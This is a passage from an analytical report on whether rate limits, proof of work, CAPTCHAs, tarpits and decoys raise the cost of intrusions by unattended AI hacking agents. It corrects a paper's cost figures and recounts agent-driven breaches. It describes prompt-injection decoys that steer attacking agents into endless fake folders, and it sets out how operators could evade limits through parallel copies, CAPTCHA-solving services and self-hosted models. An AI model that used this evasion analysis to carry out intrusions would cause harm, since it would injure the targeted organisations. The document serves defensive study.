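Singh and colleagues instead report $3.20 for computing, $144 for waiting and $147 in total. Their printed multiplications use the same inputs, so this looks like an arithmetic error. The computing figure is ten times too high and the waiting figure ten times too low. The published conference version repeats both figures.

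At $50 an hour, the correction strengthens their case because it makes the attack ten times as expensive. It also makes the result depend almost entirely on V_time, since waiting now accounts for 99.98% of the total. If waiting is free, only the computing cost remains, and that is now 32 cents instead of $3.20. The next table repeats the corrected calculation for lower values of V_time. The last column divides the attacker's cost by half a cent, Singh and colleagues' estimate of the defender's cost.

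| Value of an hour | Waiting | Computing | Total | Attacker's cost ÷ defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1,444.44 | $0.32 | $1,444.76 | 289,000 |
| $5 | $144.44 | $0.32 | $144.76 | 29,000 |
| $1 | $28.89 | $0.32 | $29.21 | 5,800 |
| 1 cent | $0.29 | $0.32 | $0.61 | 120 |
| Nothing | $0 | $0.32 | $0.32 | 64 |

Delaying an unattended agent ties up a computer, so the computer's rent is a reasonable guide to which row applies. *Flagship models*, OpenAI's price list, includes small hosted computers on which an agent can run commands. The smallest costs 3 cents for 20 minutes, or 9 cents an hour, which would put the whole attack at $2.92. One cent an hour is about $7 a month, roughly the rent of a very small private server, and several agents can share one. An attacker working from a hijacked machine, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, pays no rent.

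Singh and colleagues note that state hackers may treat their operators' hours as nearly free, and they exclude attackers "with near-zero marginal costs" from their claim that the defence deters. In 2025 that exclusion covered a few government teams. An ordinary criminal whose agent runs overnight without supervision also has near-zero marginal costs, at least for the time spent waiting.

The formula probably overstates the defence's effect in another way too. It counts eight seconds of delay for every interaction, but in Singh and colleagues' printed procedure for the gateway, only a wrong answer to the puzzle triggers the delay. An agent that solves its puzzles correctly would hardly wait at all. The multiplier γ for padded replies is also odd, since they use up bandwidth but have no obvious effect on the price of a puzzle or of an hour. Leaving it out therefore seems right, although including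 it would raise every total by half.

### Why a high ratio is not deterrence

Much of the case for Economic Denial Security rests on the ratio in the last column, which Singh and colleagues call cost asymmetry. A defender choosing between two products might reasonably care about this ratio, but an attacker has no reason to, because the attacker doesn't pay the defender's bill. The attacker cares whether the attack costs more than it is likely to bring in.

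At one cent an hour, the attacker still spends about 120 times as much as the defender. The ratio is high because the defender spends only half a cent. The attacker spends 61 cents, and few break-ins are worth so little that this would deter anyone.

Singh and colleagues correctly state in their game-theoretic section that the attacker's cost has to exceed the benefit, but they don't apply this condition to their results. After varying their assumptions, they report that the ratio stays above 100 to 1 and call this consistent with deterring attackers who value the target at less than $10,000. The ratio doesn't support that claim, because a hundred times half a cent is 50 cents. Even with the corrected total and an attacker whose time is worth $50 an hour, the defence would have to be about seven times as heavy to cost the attacker $10,000.

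Their experiments cast doubt on the ratio. On a test network of 20 devices, the defender spent between 51 cents and $1.02 per attack scenario, more than a hundred times the half cent used in the calculation. In the password-guessing scenario, the defender spent 82 cents, more than the 61 cents the baseline attack would cost an attacker whose hours cost one cent each.

### Many runs at once

The baseline attack involves 28.9 hours of waiting if one agent makes all the requests in sequence. If the operator splits the requests among ten copies of the agent, the waiting takes 2.9 hours, and with a hundred copies it takes 17 minutes. The combined waiting time across all copies is still 28.9 hours.

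For human intruders, the main burden is the total number of hours worked. A criminal group that puts ten people on a job instead of one gets the result sooner but pays for the same number of hours. The total hours cost almost nothing when agents run unattended, so the operator might care more about elapsed time, which parallel runs reduce.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted four and a half days and involved about 700 agents and roughly 17,600 recorded actions. If the company had delayed each of those actions by eight seconds, it would have added 39 hours of waiting in total, or less than three and a half minutes per agent if spread evenly.

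Splitting requests among copies of an agent saves time only if the requests don't depend on each other. Password guessing across thousands of accounts is easy to split, but moving through a network often isn't, because an agent can't search a server until it has found the password for it. If an intrusion has 20 steps that must happen in order, and each one stalls for ten minutes, it takes at least three hours and 20 minutes however many copies the operator starts. Extra copies also don't help if the defender applies the delay to the target, because requests from all the copies then wait in the same queue.

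Running more agents also uses extra tokens, as the Hugging Face attackers' message board showed. He et al. extend their formula to multiple agents by adding the time agents spend waiting for each other and the cost of coordinating them.

Singh and colleagues tested several ways an attacker could adapt. Combining them cut the slowdown from a factor of 32 to 4.2 but took eight times the resources. They also report that a botnet of 100 hijacked computers got around limits on each internet address but raised the attacker's costs a hundredfold. That increase is hard to reconcile with their formula. If 100 machines share 10,000 attempts, the number of puzzles and delays stays the same, so the cost should too. It would rise a hundredfold only if every machine made all 10,000 attempts. Elsewhere they write that spreading the puzzles over such a botnet makes each attempt cheaper.

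### What tokens cost now

If waiting is cheap, the operator's main expense is usually tokens. Providers charge separately for input, which the model reads, and output, which it writes. They charge much less for input the model has read recently. Here are current prices in dollars per million tokens, from Anthropic's developer guide *Prompt caching* and OpenAI's price list.

| Model | Input | Recently read input | Output | Earlier version, input / output |
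|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | 10.00 / 50.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 | 10.00 / 50.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | 5.00 / 25.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 2.00 / 10.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 2.00 / 10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 / 5.00 |

Model prices are mostly falling. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable's price was cut by 20% in November 2026. The small Haiku model became ten times cheaper from one version to the next. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, so the cost of finishing a task can fall even where the price per token doesn't.

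Token prices do not always fall. Google will double the prices of one of its cheaper models in January 2027, raising input from $0.75 to $1.50 per million tokens. An operator who always wants the most capable model has not seen a steady decline either. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable*, Fable 5 came out in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8.

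The middle column, the price of input the model has read recently, matters most for agents because they read the same material repeatedly. Among top-end models, that price has fallen faster than the others, from $1 per million tokens for Fable 5 to 20 cents for Fable 5.2. The ARTEX framework could use about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning in one intrusion. Its users mostly ran other models, but at Fable 5.2's prices those tokens would cost $11,200 if they were all new to the model and $280 if it had read them all recently. On Haiku 5.5, they would cost $140 and $14 respectively.

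For several models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI takes 30% off the token price for background requests that may take up to two hours, and 40% off for those that may take up to eight. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists slower processing of that older model at half price. An operator who isn't in a hurry can therefore save money by waiting. This suits bulk jobs, such as sorting through stolen files, better than a live intrusion, in which an agent takes hundreds of steps and might wait hours for each.

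Franzen reports that a fast mode for the new Claude models produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. At the 50 tokens a second assumed earlier, each hour saved adds about $12 in output charges. That is worth paying for an operator who is waiting on the agent and values their time at $50 an hour, but not for one who is asleep while it runs.

### When a pause makes the agent read everything again

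A language model keeps no memory between steps, so the software around it sends the whole history of the run each time, including instructions, earlier commands and their results. With context caching, the provider stores the model's intermediate calculations for the part that hasn't changed, which is why recently read input has a low price. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that without caching, every turn would require processing the full history again.

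A stored context can expire during a delay. Anthropic keeps one for five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used it. Customers can pay more upfront to extend this to one hour. OpenAI guarantees at least 30 minutes on its recent models, which each use also renews, and sells a 12-hour option. Google instead charges for storage by the hour, listing $4.50 per million tokens per hour for a preview version of its Gemini Pro model and $0.50 for the cheaper model whose prices are about to double.

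Suppose an agent has built up a history of 100,000 tokens when a server stalls it for an hour. The table shows how much the delay adds to the inference cost.

| Model and how the operator's software handles the pause | Extra cost of the hour |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, agent waits in one step and the stored context expires | 98 cents |
| Fable 5.2, software renews the stored context every four minutes | 28 cents |
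| Fable 5.2, agent checks the server every minute | about $1.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, agent waits in one step and the stored context expires | 96 cents |
| Gemini Pro preview, operator pays to store the context | 45 cents |
| Gemini Pro preview, operator drops the context and the model rereads it | 18 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, agent waits in one step and the stored context expires | about 1 cent |

The third row assumes that each check adds about 100 tokens of input and 100 of output. This case costs the most because the agent keeps using tokens while it waits, but it still costs only 3% as much as a human paid $50 an hour.

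Most of these costs are per pause. Once the stored context has expired, the operator pays for one rereading, whether the stall lasts an hour or a week. The length of each pause therefore affects the bill more than the total delay does. The eight-second delays in Economic Denial Security are too short to make a context expire. A single one-hour stall would make it expire once, while ten six-minute stalls with a step between them would do so ten times under Anthropic's default and cost $9.80.

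This calculation is based on price lists, and nobody has tried the defence. An operator could also get around it easily by spending an extra 60 cents to store those 100,000 tokens for an hour instead of five minutes, after which six-minute stalls would no longer matter. Under OpenAI's default terms, they already don't matter.

A working agent costs its operator more per hour than a stalled one. Suppose an agent running on Fable 5.2 acts every 20 seconds, each time rereading 100,000 stored tokens, taking in 1,000 new ones and writing 300. Each step costs about 4 cents, so an hour costs about $7.50. A defender who wants to raise the operator's costs should therefore prefer obstacles that keep the agent busy to ones that make it wait, although experiments are needed to measure how many steps decoys really waste.

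### When time runs out

A delay hurts an unattended attack most when something the attacker needs won't last. The loss is then roughly the value of the opportunity multiplied by the chance that it disappears during the delay, and has little to do with wages or tokens.

Suppose a software flaw would get an operator into a network worth $10,000 to them. If the owner takes ten days on average to install the patch, and is equally likely to do it on any day, the operator has about a 0.4% chance of losing the opportunity each hour. An hour of delay then costs the operator about $42 on average, even if nobody is awake, which is close to the $50 that Singh and colleagues assumed. For a network worth $100, it costs 42 cents. The example is invented, but it shows why a single hourly rate for all attackers is a poor guide.

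An hour's delay may matter little to an operator with hundreds of targets, because the agents can attack another organization while the first attack is stalled. Human criminals can also switch targets, but a person has to stop working on one to start on another.

Passwords, login sessions and temporary cloud credentials also expire, and the operator then loses the access they gave all at once. Suppose a stolen session lasts an hour and the agent needs 200 requests of five seconds each, or about 17 minutes. Adding eight seconds to each request stretches this to 43 minutes, and the attack still succeeds. Adding 15 seconds stretches it to 67 minutes, so the session expires before the agent finishes, and the attack fails unless the agent can log in again or split the requests among several copies. The short-lived servers on Dykstra and colleagues' list of sludge techniques work in a similar way,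 because rebuilding a server removes any foothold an intruder had on it.

Operators set some deadlines themselves. Many give their agents a fixed time limit so that a stuck run doesn't keep spending money. With an eight-hour limit, a single agent facing the delays in Singh and colleagues' baseline would complete 3,600 of its 13,000 interactions. But an operator can choose a longer limit, just as Landsborough and colleagues could have changed the 600-second cutoff in their scripted attack. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5 can work for days at a time. An operator who worries about the bill would do better to limit tokens, because an agent uses very few while it waits. Or they could split the work among four copies, which would get through the delays in just over seven hours.

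Accounts with the model's provider can be scarce too. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists subscriptions from $17 to $200 a month, most of which limit use over five hours and over a week. Only verified accounts on the most expensive plan have no five-hour limit. A $200 subscription costs 27 cents an hour whether or not the agent does anything, so an hour's delay wastes at most that much. It may waste nothing, because a stalled agent doesn't use up its allowance, and an operator who has already hit the five-hour limit has to wait anyway.

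Accounts on the target's side are often harder to replace. When attackers depend on a few exposed credentials, as those at Hugging Face did, every extra hour gives the owners more time to notice and cancel one.

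## Which attacks do rate limits slow, and which do they leave untouched?

An unattended agent can wait out a delay for pennies if the defender lets it try again afterwards. Some rate limits allow another try and others don't, which matters a great deal against an attacker with unlimited patience. The number of attempts an attack needs matters just as much. Guessing a login code can take hundreds of thousands of attempts, while logging in with a stolen password may take one.

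### Four ways to limit attempts

The most common design is the token bucket. Its tokens have nothing to do with the ones a language model reads, so "permits" is a clearer word here. Each user starts with a bucket of, say, ten permits, and the server adds one every six minutes until the bucket is full. Each request uses up a permit, and the server refuses requests while the bucket is empty. In t hours a user can make at most

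b + r × t

requests, where b is the size of the bucket and r is the number of permits added per hour. The bucket lets an ordinary user make a few quick requests in a row. Over thousands of requests only r matters.

Login systems often use rising delays instead. The server makes the user wait after a wrong password, and longer after each further mistake. In Singh and colleagues' defence, for example, the delay doubles with every failure until it reaches a maximum.

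Account lockout blocks all logins to an account after a set number of failed attempts. Some systems lift the lockout after half an hour, while others keep it until the owner proves who they are. Proof of work, such as the puzzles in Singh and colleagues' defence, makes each attempt take some computing time.

Most of these measures only delay an agent, which gets another attempt if it waits or computes for long enough. A lockout that doesn't expire is a hard cap, because waiting doesn't give the attacker more attempts after it has used up the allowed failures.

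### Guessing a six-digit code

Suppose a login asks for a six-digit code, and the server locks the account for 30 minutes after five wrong ones. That allows ten tries an hour. There are a million possible codes, so an attacker who works through them will need 500,000 tries on average. At ten an hour this takes 50,000 hours, or more than five and a half years, and a faster model wouldn't shorten the search.

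This assumes the code stays the same, but codes sent to a phone usually expire. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires them to become invalid after ten minutes. A wrong guess at one code doesn't rule out that number for the next, so the average search doubles to a million tries, or 100,000 hours.

Rate limits don't slow an attacker who has stolen a credential that the login accepts as it is, such as the session of someone who has already entered the login code. The attacker needs only one request, so cutting the limit from ten an hour to one would make no difference. Such thefts are common. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) cites a Verizon report in which attackers first got in with stolen credentials in 22% of confirmed breaches.

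### A rate and a cap

The current US rule, in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), allows at most 100 consecutive failed logins with one authenticator, such as a password or a code generator, on one account. The service must then disable that authenticator, and the owner has to link it to the account again before using it. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a lucky guess at a six-digit code against the trouble of recovering a disabled account. Agencies may set a lower limit.

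An older checklist from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes web security standards, uses the same number differently. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks* allows no more than 100 failures an hour on one account. The table shows what each rule would allow an attacker who spends a year guessing at a code that keeps changing.

| Rule | Most guesses in a year | Chance of a correct guess |
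|---|---|---|
| 100 failures an hour (OWASP) | 876,000 | 58% |
| 10 tries an hour | 87,600 | 8.4% |
| 100 failures in a row, then disabled (NIST) | 100 | 0.01% |

Neither a person nor a criminal group with paid staff is likely to spend a year on this, but an agent or a simple script could. Automation therefore makes the choice between a rate limit and a cap more important.

NIST's cap is weaker than it looks because it counts only consecutive failures. When the real owner logs in, the service should disregard earlier failures. If the owner logs in every day and the attacker always stops at 99 failures, the attacker gets about 36,000 guesses a year and a 3% to 4% chance of guessing correctly. The service can close this gap by also tracking total failures. NIST does close a similar gap by forbidding services to reset the count when they send the user a new code.

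The number of guesses an attacker needs depends on which passwords people choose. An attacker could guess one of the hundred most common passwords before reaching the limit, however strictly the service enforces it. NIST therefore requires services to reject common and leaked passwords, and says the list of rejected passwords should be long enough to cover what an attacker could guess within the limit.

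Hard caps also let attackers lock people out of their own accounts, because anyone who knows a username can enter wrong passwords until the cap is reached. CSF Tools' *03.01.08: Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, which reprints a related NIST rule, explains that most automatic lockouts are temporary for this reason. A temporary lockout only delays further guesses.

NIST suggests making the user wait longer as failed logins approach the cap, for example from 30 seconds up to an hour. The delay is mainly meant to protect the account's owner from being locked out. If the wait doubles each time until it reaches an hour, an attacker needs almost four days to use up 100 tries. An agent can easily wait that long, but the owner can log in during that time and reset the count.

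### Limits protect in proportion to the attempts an attack needs

The code example generalizes. Let n be the number of attempts an attack needs and r the number of attempts an hour that the server allows before it refuses more. The server keeps a separate count for each address, account or whatever else it limits. Let k be the number of separate counts over which the attacker can spread the attempts. The attack then takes about

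n ÷ (k × r) hours

If the server instead sets a hard cap of M attempts per count, an attacker who can spread attempts across k counts gets k × M in total, and the attack fails if it needs more. In both cases, the protection grows with n, the number of attempts the attack needs. Neither limit protects against an attack that needs only one attempt, unless the server allows no requests at all.

Attackers can also exploit some software flaws with a single well-aimed request, and Singh and colleagues exclude these one-shot attacks from what their defence covers. Guessing, searching for unknown flaws and copying large amounts of data take many requests or many bytes, and the same formula applies to these. If a network limited outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, Landsborough and colleagues' script would take 14 hours to copy the five gigabytes it had to steal.

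Most intrusions include some steps that need few requests and others that need many. An agent may need one request to log in with a stolen password and then thousands to explore the network, so a limit that does nothing at the login page could still slow the agent once it is inside, if the limit is low enough. The agents that broke into Hugging Face averaged fewer than three recorded actions a minute. A limit of one request a second, which would be strict for a busy service, would have allowed them to continue at that pace.

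### It matters what the server counts

The attacker controls k, and AI agents make it easier to raise because an operator can run many copies. How much a higher k helps the attacker depends on what the server counts.

In the code example, the server counts tries on the account, so using more computers doesn't give an attacker more tries. If the server instead allowed ten tries an hour from each network address, an attacker with 1,000 addresses would find a fixed code in about 50 hours on average instead of 50,000.

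Per-account limits have a different weakness. An attacker who will accept any account can spread guesses across many. With 1,000 accounts and ten guesses an hour on each, finding the first correct six-digit code takes about 100 hours on average. The attacker would normally need all 1,000 passwords first, since the code is usually a second check. Attackers who try leaked usernames and passwords on other websites need only one try per account, so a per-account limit never stops them. Ousat and colleagues cite Akamai, which delivers and protects web traffic, as counting 193 billion such attempts in 2024.

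| What the server counts | How an attacker gets more attempts | Legitimate users who suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Uses more addresses | People who share an address |
| Client, such as a browser or a program's access key | Starts or registers more clients | People who clear their browser or change devices |
| Account | Spreads the attempts over many accounts | Owners whom an attacker locks out |
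| Protected resource, such as a login page or database | Can't, because all attempts share one count | Everyone else who uses the resource |

Counting by resource is the strictest choice, since k is 1 whatever the attacker does. But the attacker can then use up everyone's allowance, which makes this method unsuitable for a public website. It works better for a resource that few people need often, such as a store of administrator passwords or a tool that exports the whole customer database. A company could allow one export a day and inconvenience almost nobody.

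Services could once treat each address as roughly one person. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) argues that this no longer works, and cites an estimate that automated traffic made up more than 53% of web traffic in 2025. Services have therefore looked for ways to charge for each attempt or to check that a human is making it.

### Proof of work

Proof of work is appealing because the server can require computation for every request without knowing who sent it. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed it in 1992 to deter junk email. The sender's computer would spend a few seconds solving a puzzle for each message, which would hardly bother a person who writes ten emails a day but would make it impractical to send millions.

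Laurie and Clayton made the best-known objection in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), where they calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. They estimated that spammers might earn as much as 0.1 cents per email, and would then make a profit unless the puzzles limited each of their machines to 2,000 emails a day, or one every 43 seconds or so. That limit is about 33 times the 60 legitimate emails a day that the average computer sent. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even puzzles designed to reduce differences in speed took the slowest machines four times as long as the fastest, so the slowest could send only about eight times the average.

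Spammers can also hijack machines instead of buying them. If they hijacked a million, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, with a puzzle that takes 346 seconds per message. The margin falls to about four. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Spread evenly over the day, the two limits come to 83 and 11 emails an hour, which would have inconvenienced 5% and 13% of legitimate users.

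Later proposals mostly tried to avoid requiring the same amount of work from every sender. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, would have required work only from suspected spammers. Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, based the amount on the sender's reputation. An unknown address would need 346 seconds of computation per email, falling to 50 seconds after 50 messages that nobody flagged as spam. Liu and Camp calculate that a new sender's first 525 emails would take about 13 seconds each on average, which can't be right because the scheme's minimum is 50 seconds.

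The idea is sound, since it makes the work hard only for senders who look suspicious. But the server then has to identify suspicious senders, which proof of work was supposed to make unnecessary. Rough accuracy may be good enough, because an honest sender flagged by mistake loses only some computing time and the email still arrives.

Proof of work is also a weak deterrent to AI agents because they are already expensive to run. One step by an agent running on Claude Fable 5.2 costs about 4 cents, as much as 1,600 of Singh and colleagues' baseline puzzles, so the operator won't notice the cost of one more puzzle. To double the cost of a step, the defender would have to make the puzzle 1,600 times as hard. If the original puzzle took a visitor's phone one second, the harder one would take 27 minutes.

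Puzzles remain useful against floods of requests that take little computation to send. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes how a server can wait to allocate memory and connections until it has checked a client's solution, which protects its capacity when an attacker opens thousands of connections at once.

The most visible recent use of proof of work is Anubis, a free program that website owners use to keep out AI scrapers. Its maker's announcement, *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, says that most scrapers fail because they can't run the JavaScript that solves the puzzle, and that Anubis lets through any that solve it. The computation required was therefore a secondary obstacle at first. In August 2025, however, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported trouble in a post that moelf shared as *It seems like the AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis challenges*. According to *On the Internet,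 Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), the program's own documentation acknowledges that proof of work should be combined with stronger methods, such as recognizing a client by the technical details of its browser.

### CAPTCHAs and puzzles for language models

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the squares of a photo that contain a bus. Websites often show one after a few failed logins. Companies have long sold CAPTCHA solutions, at first by paying people to solve the tests by hand.

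Ousat and colleagues tested seven of these services and eight AI agents that operate a browser. They built small websites and protected them with four widely used products. The services passed the puzzle-based tests 100% of the time, at list prices between 10 cents and $5 per thousand. A CAPTCHA therefore adds a small fee to each attempt, and the total grows in proportion to the number of attempts. Half a million guesses would cost $50 to $2,500, while one login with a stolen password would cost at most half a cent.

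The same services succeeded only 23% of the time on average against reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle. It scores each visit from 0 to 1, and the website sets the minimum score. Ousat and colleagues found one of the four products on nearly 36,000 sites, 67% of which used this version. Agents got past it once they had a browser and an account with an established history, and this added no measurable cost to each further attempt. The supply of trusted accounts can then limit the attacker, but only if the website also limits attempts per account.

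These results come from test sites with standard settings, and a bank that tunes its defences might do better. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA and found that agents had more trouble when they had to solve the puzzles themselves. On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90%, the next best model 74% and the worst 9%. Scores fell when the researchers put distracting material around the puzzle, and fell further when the agent's clicks and drags also had to look like a genuine attempt.

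Newer models are better at solving CAPTCHAs, and a moderate failure rate is a weak defence. Opus 4.6 did worst at clicking icons in the right order, but still succeeded 55.5% of the time. If each try is independent, it needs fewer than two tries on average. Failure isn't much of an obstacle unless the website counts failed CAPTCHAs towards a cap.

In *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) set puzzles that language models can solve only by generating a lot of tokens. Each puzzle hides a word. To find it, the visitor answers a clue for each letter, such as the name of the ancient epic about the siege of Troy, and puts the first letters of the answers together. The website prepares the puzzles in advance and only has to compare one word, so checking an answer takes very little computation.

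Solving a gate's puzzle cost up to 9.2 times as much as generating it. As with Economic Denial Security, this ratio doesn't determine whether an attack is still worth it. If a puzzle took 10,000 output tokens to solve, it would cost 40 cents on Fable 5.2 but only half a cent on the small Haiku 5.5, and an operator would use the cheapest model that can solve it. Kumar and colleagues designed the gates against mass scraping and flooding, where even half a cent adds up, but an intruder who has to pass only one gate per session would barely notice the expense.

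### Limits on the model

An operator who rents a model also faces the provider's limits on tokens, which an agent uses at every step of the intrusion. An operator with a stolen password avoids a website's limit on login attempts entirely, but the agent still needs the model, and therefore tokens, for all the work that follows.

Usage caps delay an intrusion. If a provider allowed each account two million input tokens a minute, one account would take 11 hours and 40 minutes to send the 1.4 billion tokens that ARTEX could use on planning, and ten accounts would take 70 minutes. Anthropic's five-hour and weekly subscription limits also cause delays, but longer ones, because the allowance resets after each period. Providers set these caps mainly to divide computing capacity among paying customers. A cap low enough to stop an intrusion would also stop a programmer who uses agents all day.

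Suspending an account is a hard cap, so it works even if the attack needs only one more request. But the provider has to notice the abuse first. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the GTG-1002 campaign as it identified them, during an investigation that lasted about ten days. A suspension after a week would stop a seven-week campaign like the one against the Mexican government, but would be too late against agents as quick as those in Unit 42's ransomware case.

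If the operator can open another account within minutes, suspending the first one only delays the attack. Identity and payment checks make new accounts harder to get, but an operator can use somebody else's, as the attacker Unit 42 described did. Tracing that abuse would have led the provider to the victim's account.

None of this applies to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't monitor such a copy or switch it off. Commercial hosts that run open-weight models can suspend customers, but the operator can move the same model to another host or a rented machine. Most of the ARTEX users in the FBI's study chose small models from DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. Cutting those users off from DeepSeek's own service would therefore have caused them some delay and extra work at most.

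Operators who run their own model are still limited by the speed of their hardware. A machine that reads 10,000 tokens a second would need 39 hours to read the 1.4 billion, so running one's own model can be slower than renting one under a provider's cap. But this only delays a patient operator, since nobody can refuse the requests.

### Who else pays

Every limit also affects people who have done nothing wrong, often more than it affects the attacker. Porcelli notes that websites most often challenge people who share a network address, especially users of Tor, which hides a person's location by sending traffic through other people's computers. Ousat and colleagues write that puzzles measurably drive visitors away, which is one reason websites have moved to scores that visitors don't see.

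Puzzles that are hard enough for a modern agent can be even harder for people. Kumar and colleagues tested human participants, who spent 11 minutes on the gates and solved only some of them. An agent using a browser solved them all in two to five minutes, and one connected directly to the service got in within 17 seconds. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting people skip the gates by proving who they are in another way. That seems necessary, but it means the website has to check identities again.

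More and more people also use AI agents to shop, make bookings or do research. Such an agent may open as many pages in a minute as its user would in an hour, and so exceed rate limits that the website set for humans. CAPTCHAs can also block legitimate agents while letting criminal ones through, because a legitimate agent may stop and ask its user for help, while a criminal's agent pays a solving service a fraction of a cent.

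Websites have reasons to restrict automated visitors. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that in mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, compared with about 14 for Google's search crawler. That July, Cloudflare, which handles over 16% of internet traffic, began to block AI crawlers by default. A website that can't tell these bulk crawlers from one person's assistant may well block both.

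One remedy is for automated programs to sign their requests, so that a website can recognize each program and give it a separate limit. Porcelli describes work on a standard for this. Signing helps legitimate programs, but attackers have no reason to do it.

Porcelli proposes setting limits per person. Each person would show an issuer the digital identity document in their EU wallet and receive a limited number of anonymous passes. Websites would accept a pass without learning whose it is. A person could let an agent use some of their passes, but an operator with 1,000 agents would have no more attempts than any other individual, which would bring k back down to 1.

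The scheme can't fully enforce this yet, because it needs wallets that stop one person from collecting passes under several pseudonyms. People might also sell their passes. Porcelli cites Idena, an earlier system that verified people through tests they all took at the same time, whose users rented out their identities. An intruder with a stolen password would still need only one pass.

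## Do decoys and traps use up an agent's budget?

A decoy should use up more of an agent's budget than a tarpit does, because a busy agent costs its operator more than a waiting one. Several research teams have built decoys for this purpose since 2024, and their experiments show that decoys can use up many of an agent's steps. It is less clear that this protects the real target, because the agent may still break in with its remaining steps.

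### The first traps for language models

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presented Mantis, one of the first defences aimed at language models. Mantis counters attacking agents with prompt injection, a technique that criminals use against ordinary AI assistants. It hides instructions in material that the agent reads, in the hope that the agent will follow them.

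Mantis puts an easy decoy next to the real services, such as a file server that anyone can enter without a password. When an agent breaks into the decoy, the server's reply includes text that a person at a terminal wouldn't see. This text directs the agent to a fake file system that supposedly contains the data it needs. Every folder the agent opens contains new folders, with names like "credentials_dump", so the search never ends. Pasquini and colleagues call this an agent-tarpit, although it holds the attacker by giving it more to search rather than by replying slowly.

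The test of the agent-tarpit used three deliberately easy practice machines and three agents that ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each attack could last up to 30 rounds. Without a defence, the agents succeeded in 134 of 150 attacks. With the tarpit, they succeeded in five, and in 143 they were still inside it when the rounds ran out.

The experiment can't show that the agents would continue "indefinitely", as Pasquini and colleagues write. The agents typically spent four or five rounds outside the tarpit, which left about 25 inside it. The team's separate measurement of the tarpit's cost stopped after ten rounds.

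The cost also depended heavily on the software around the model. Mantis can list thousands of folders at a time to make the agent read more. The expense was highest for an agent that copied recent results into each new prompt, lower for one that summarized them first, and very low for one that cut off long text. An operator can therefore avoid much of the expense without changing the model.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) takes a broader approach with a free tool called CHeaT, which plants false but plausible text where an attacker is likely to read it, such as in logs, file names and hidden comments in web pages. Only one of its 15 techniques requires prompt injection.

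Several of the techniques waste an agent's effort. In one test, an agent found a folder called "private_docs" that contained 250 folders, each inside the last. Over 20 trials, it consistently went to the bottom. In another test, the researchers got an agent to list more than 2,000 files. The list stayed in the agent's history and made every later step take 60 times as long. They also wrote three files that pointed to one another in a loop as the place to find a password. GPT-4o identified the loop but continued in order to "double check", and by the eighth time round it was making up passwords.

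For a full test, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted ten such pieces of text on each of 11 practice machines. An agent running on GPT-4o attacked each machine three times and never got in. It also never got into four of the machines without the defence, so the results on those four aren't evidence that the defence works.

When the researchers described these tricks in GPT-4o's instructions, the traps' success rate fell from 84% to 1%. But the agent also treated 94% of harmless material as a trap, which would leave it barely able to attack anything.

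### What newer models did to the traps

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expected the weaknesses that CHeaT exploits to last, because they attributed them to how language models work and learn. But developers increasingly train models to resist injected instructions, as Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues note in *Say Shibboleth* (2026). Newer models have also become better at ignoring plain misinformation.

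Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, adapted 13 traps from this earlier work and planted them all in web applications with real security flaws. They call these traps static because their content doesn't change during the attack. The attacking agents ran on four recent models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. The traps had no effect on how many applications each model broke into. Eight of the 13 got no response. Each of the other five used up one or two of the agent's actions, which cost less than ten cents at 4 cents a step.

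From the agents' records, Wang and colleagues identified three reasons for this failure:

- Six traps didn't fit what the agent was trying to do. An agent that suspects a flaw in a website's login form has little use for a comment about an unrelated private script, so it ignored the comment.
- Five traps were too easy to check. One claimed that the server had a user called "LLM" with a weak password, in the hope that the agent would spend hours guessing it. The agent looked at the server's list of users, found nobody by that name and moved on.
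- Two traps disguised text with special characters when the agent already had better evidence. It worked out what the text really said and continued with an attack that it had already confirmed.

The trail of enticing folders led models of GPT-4o's generation through 250 levels, but a similar lure in the new test used up two of an agent's actions. The newer models ignored the traps and still broke into as many applications as before, so they also avoided the excessive suspicion that severely hampered GPT-4o.

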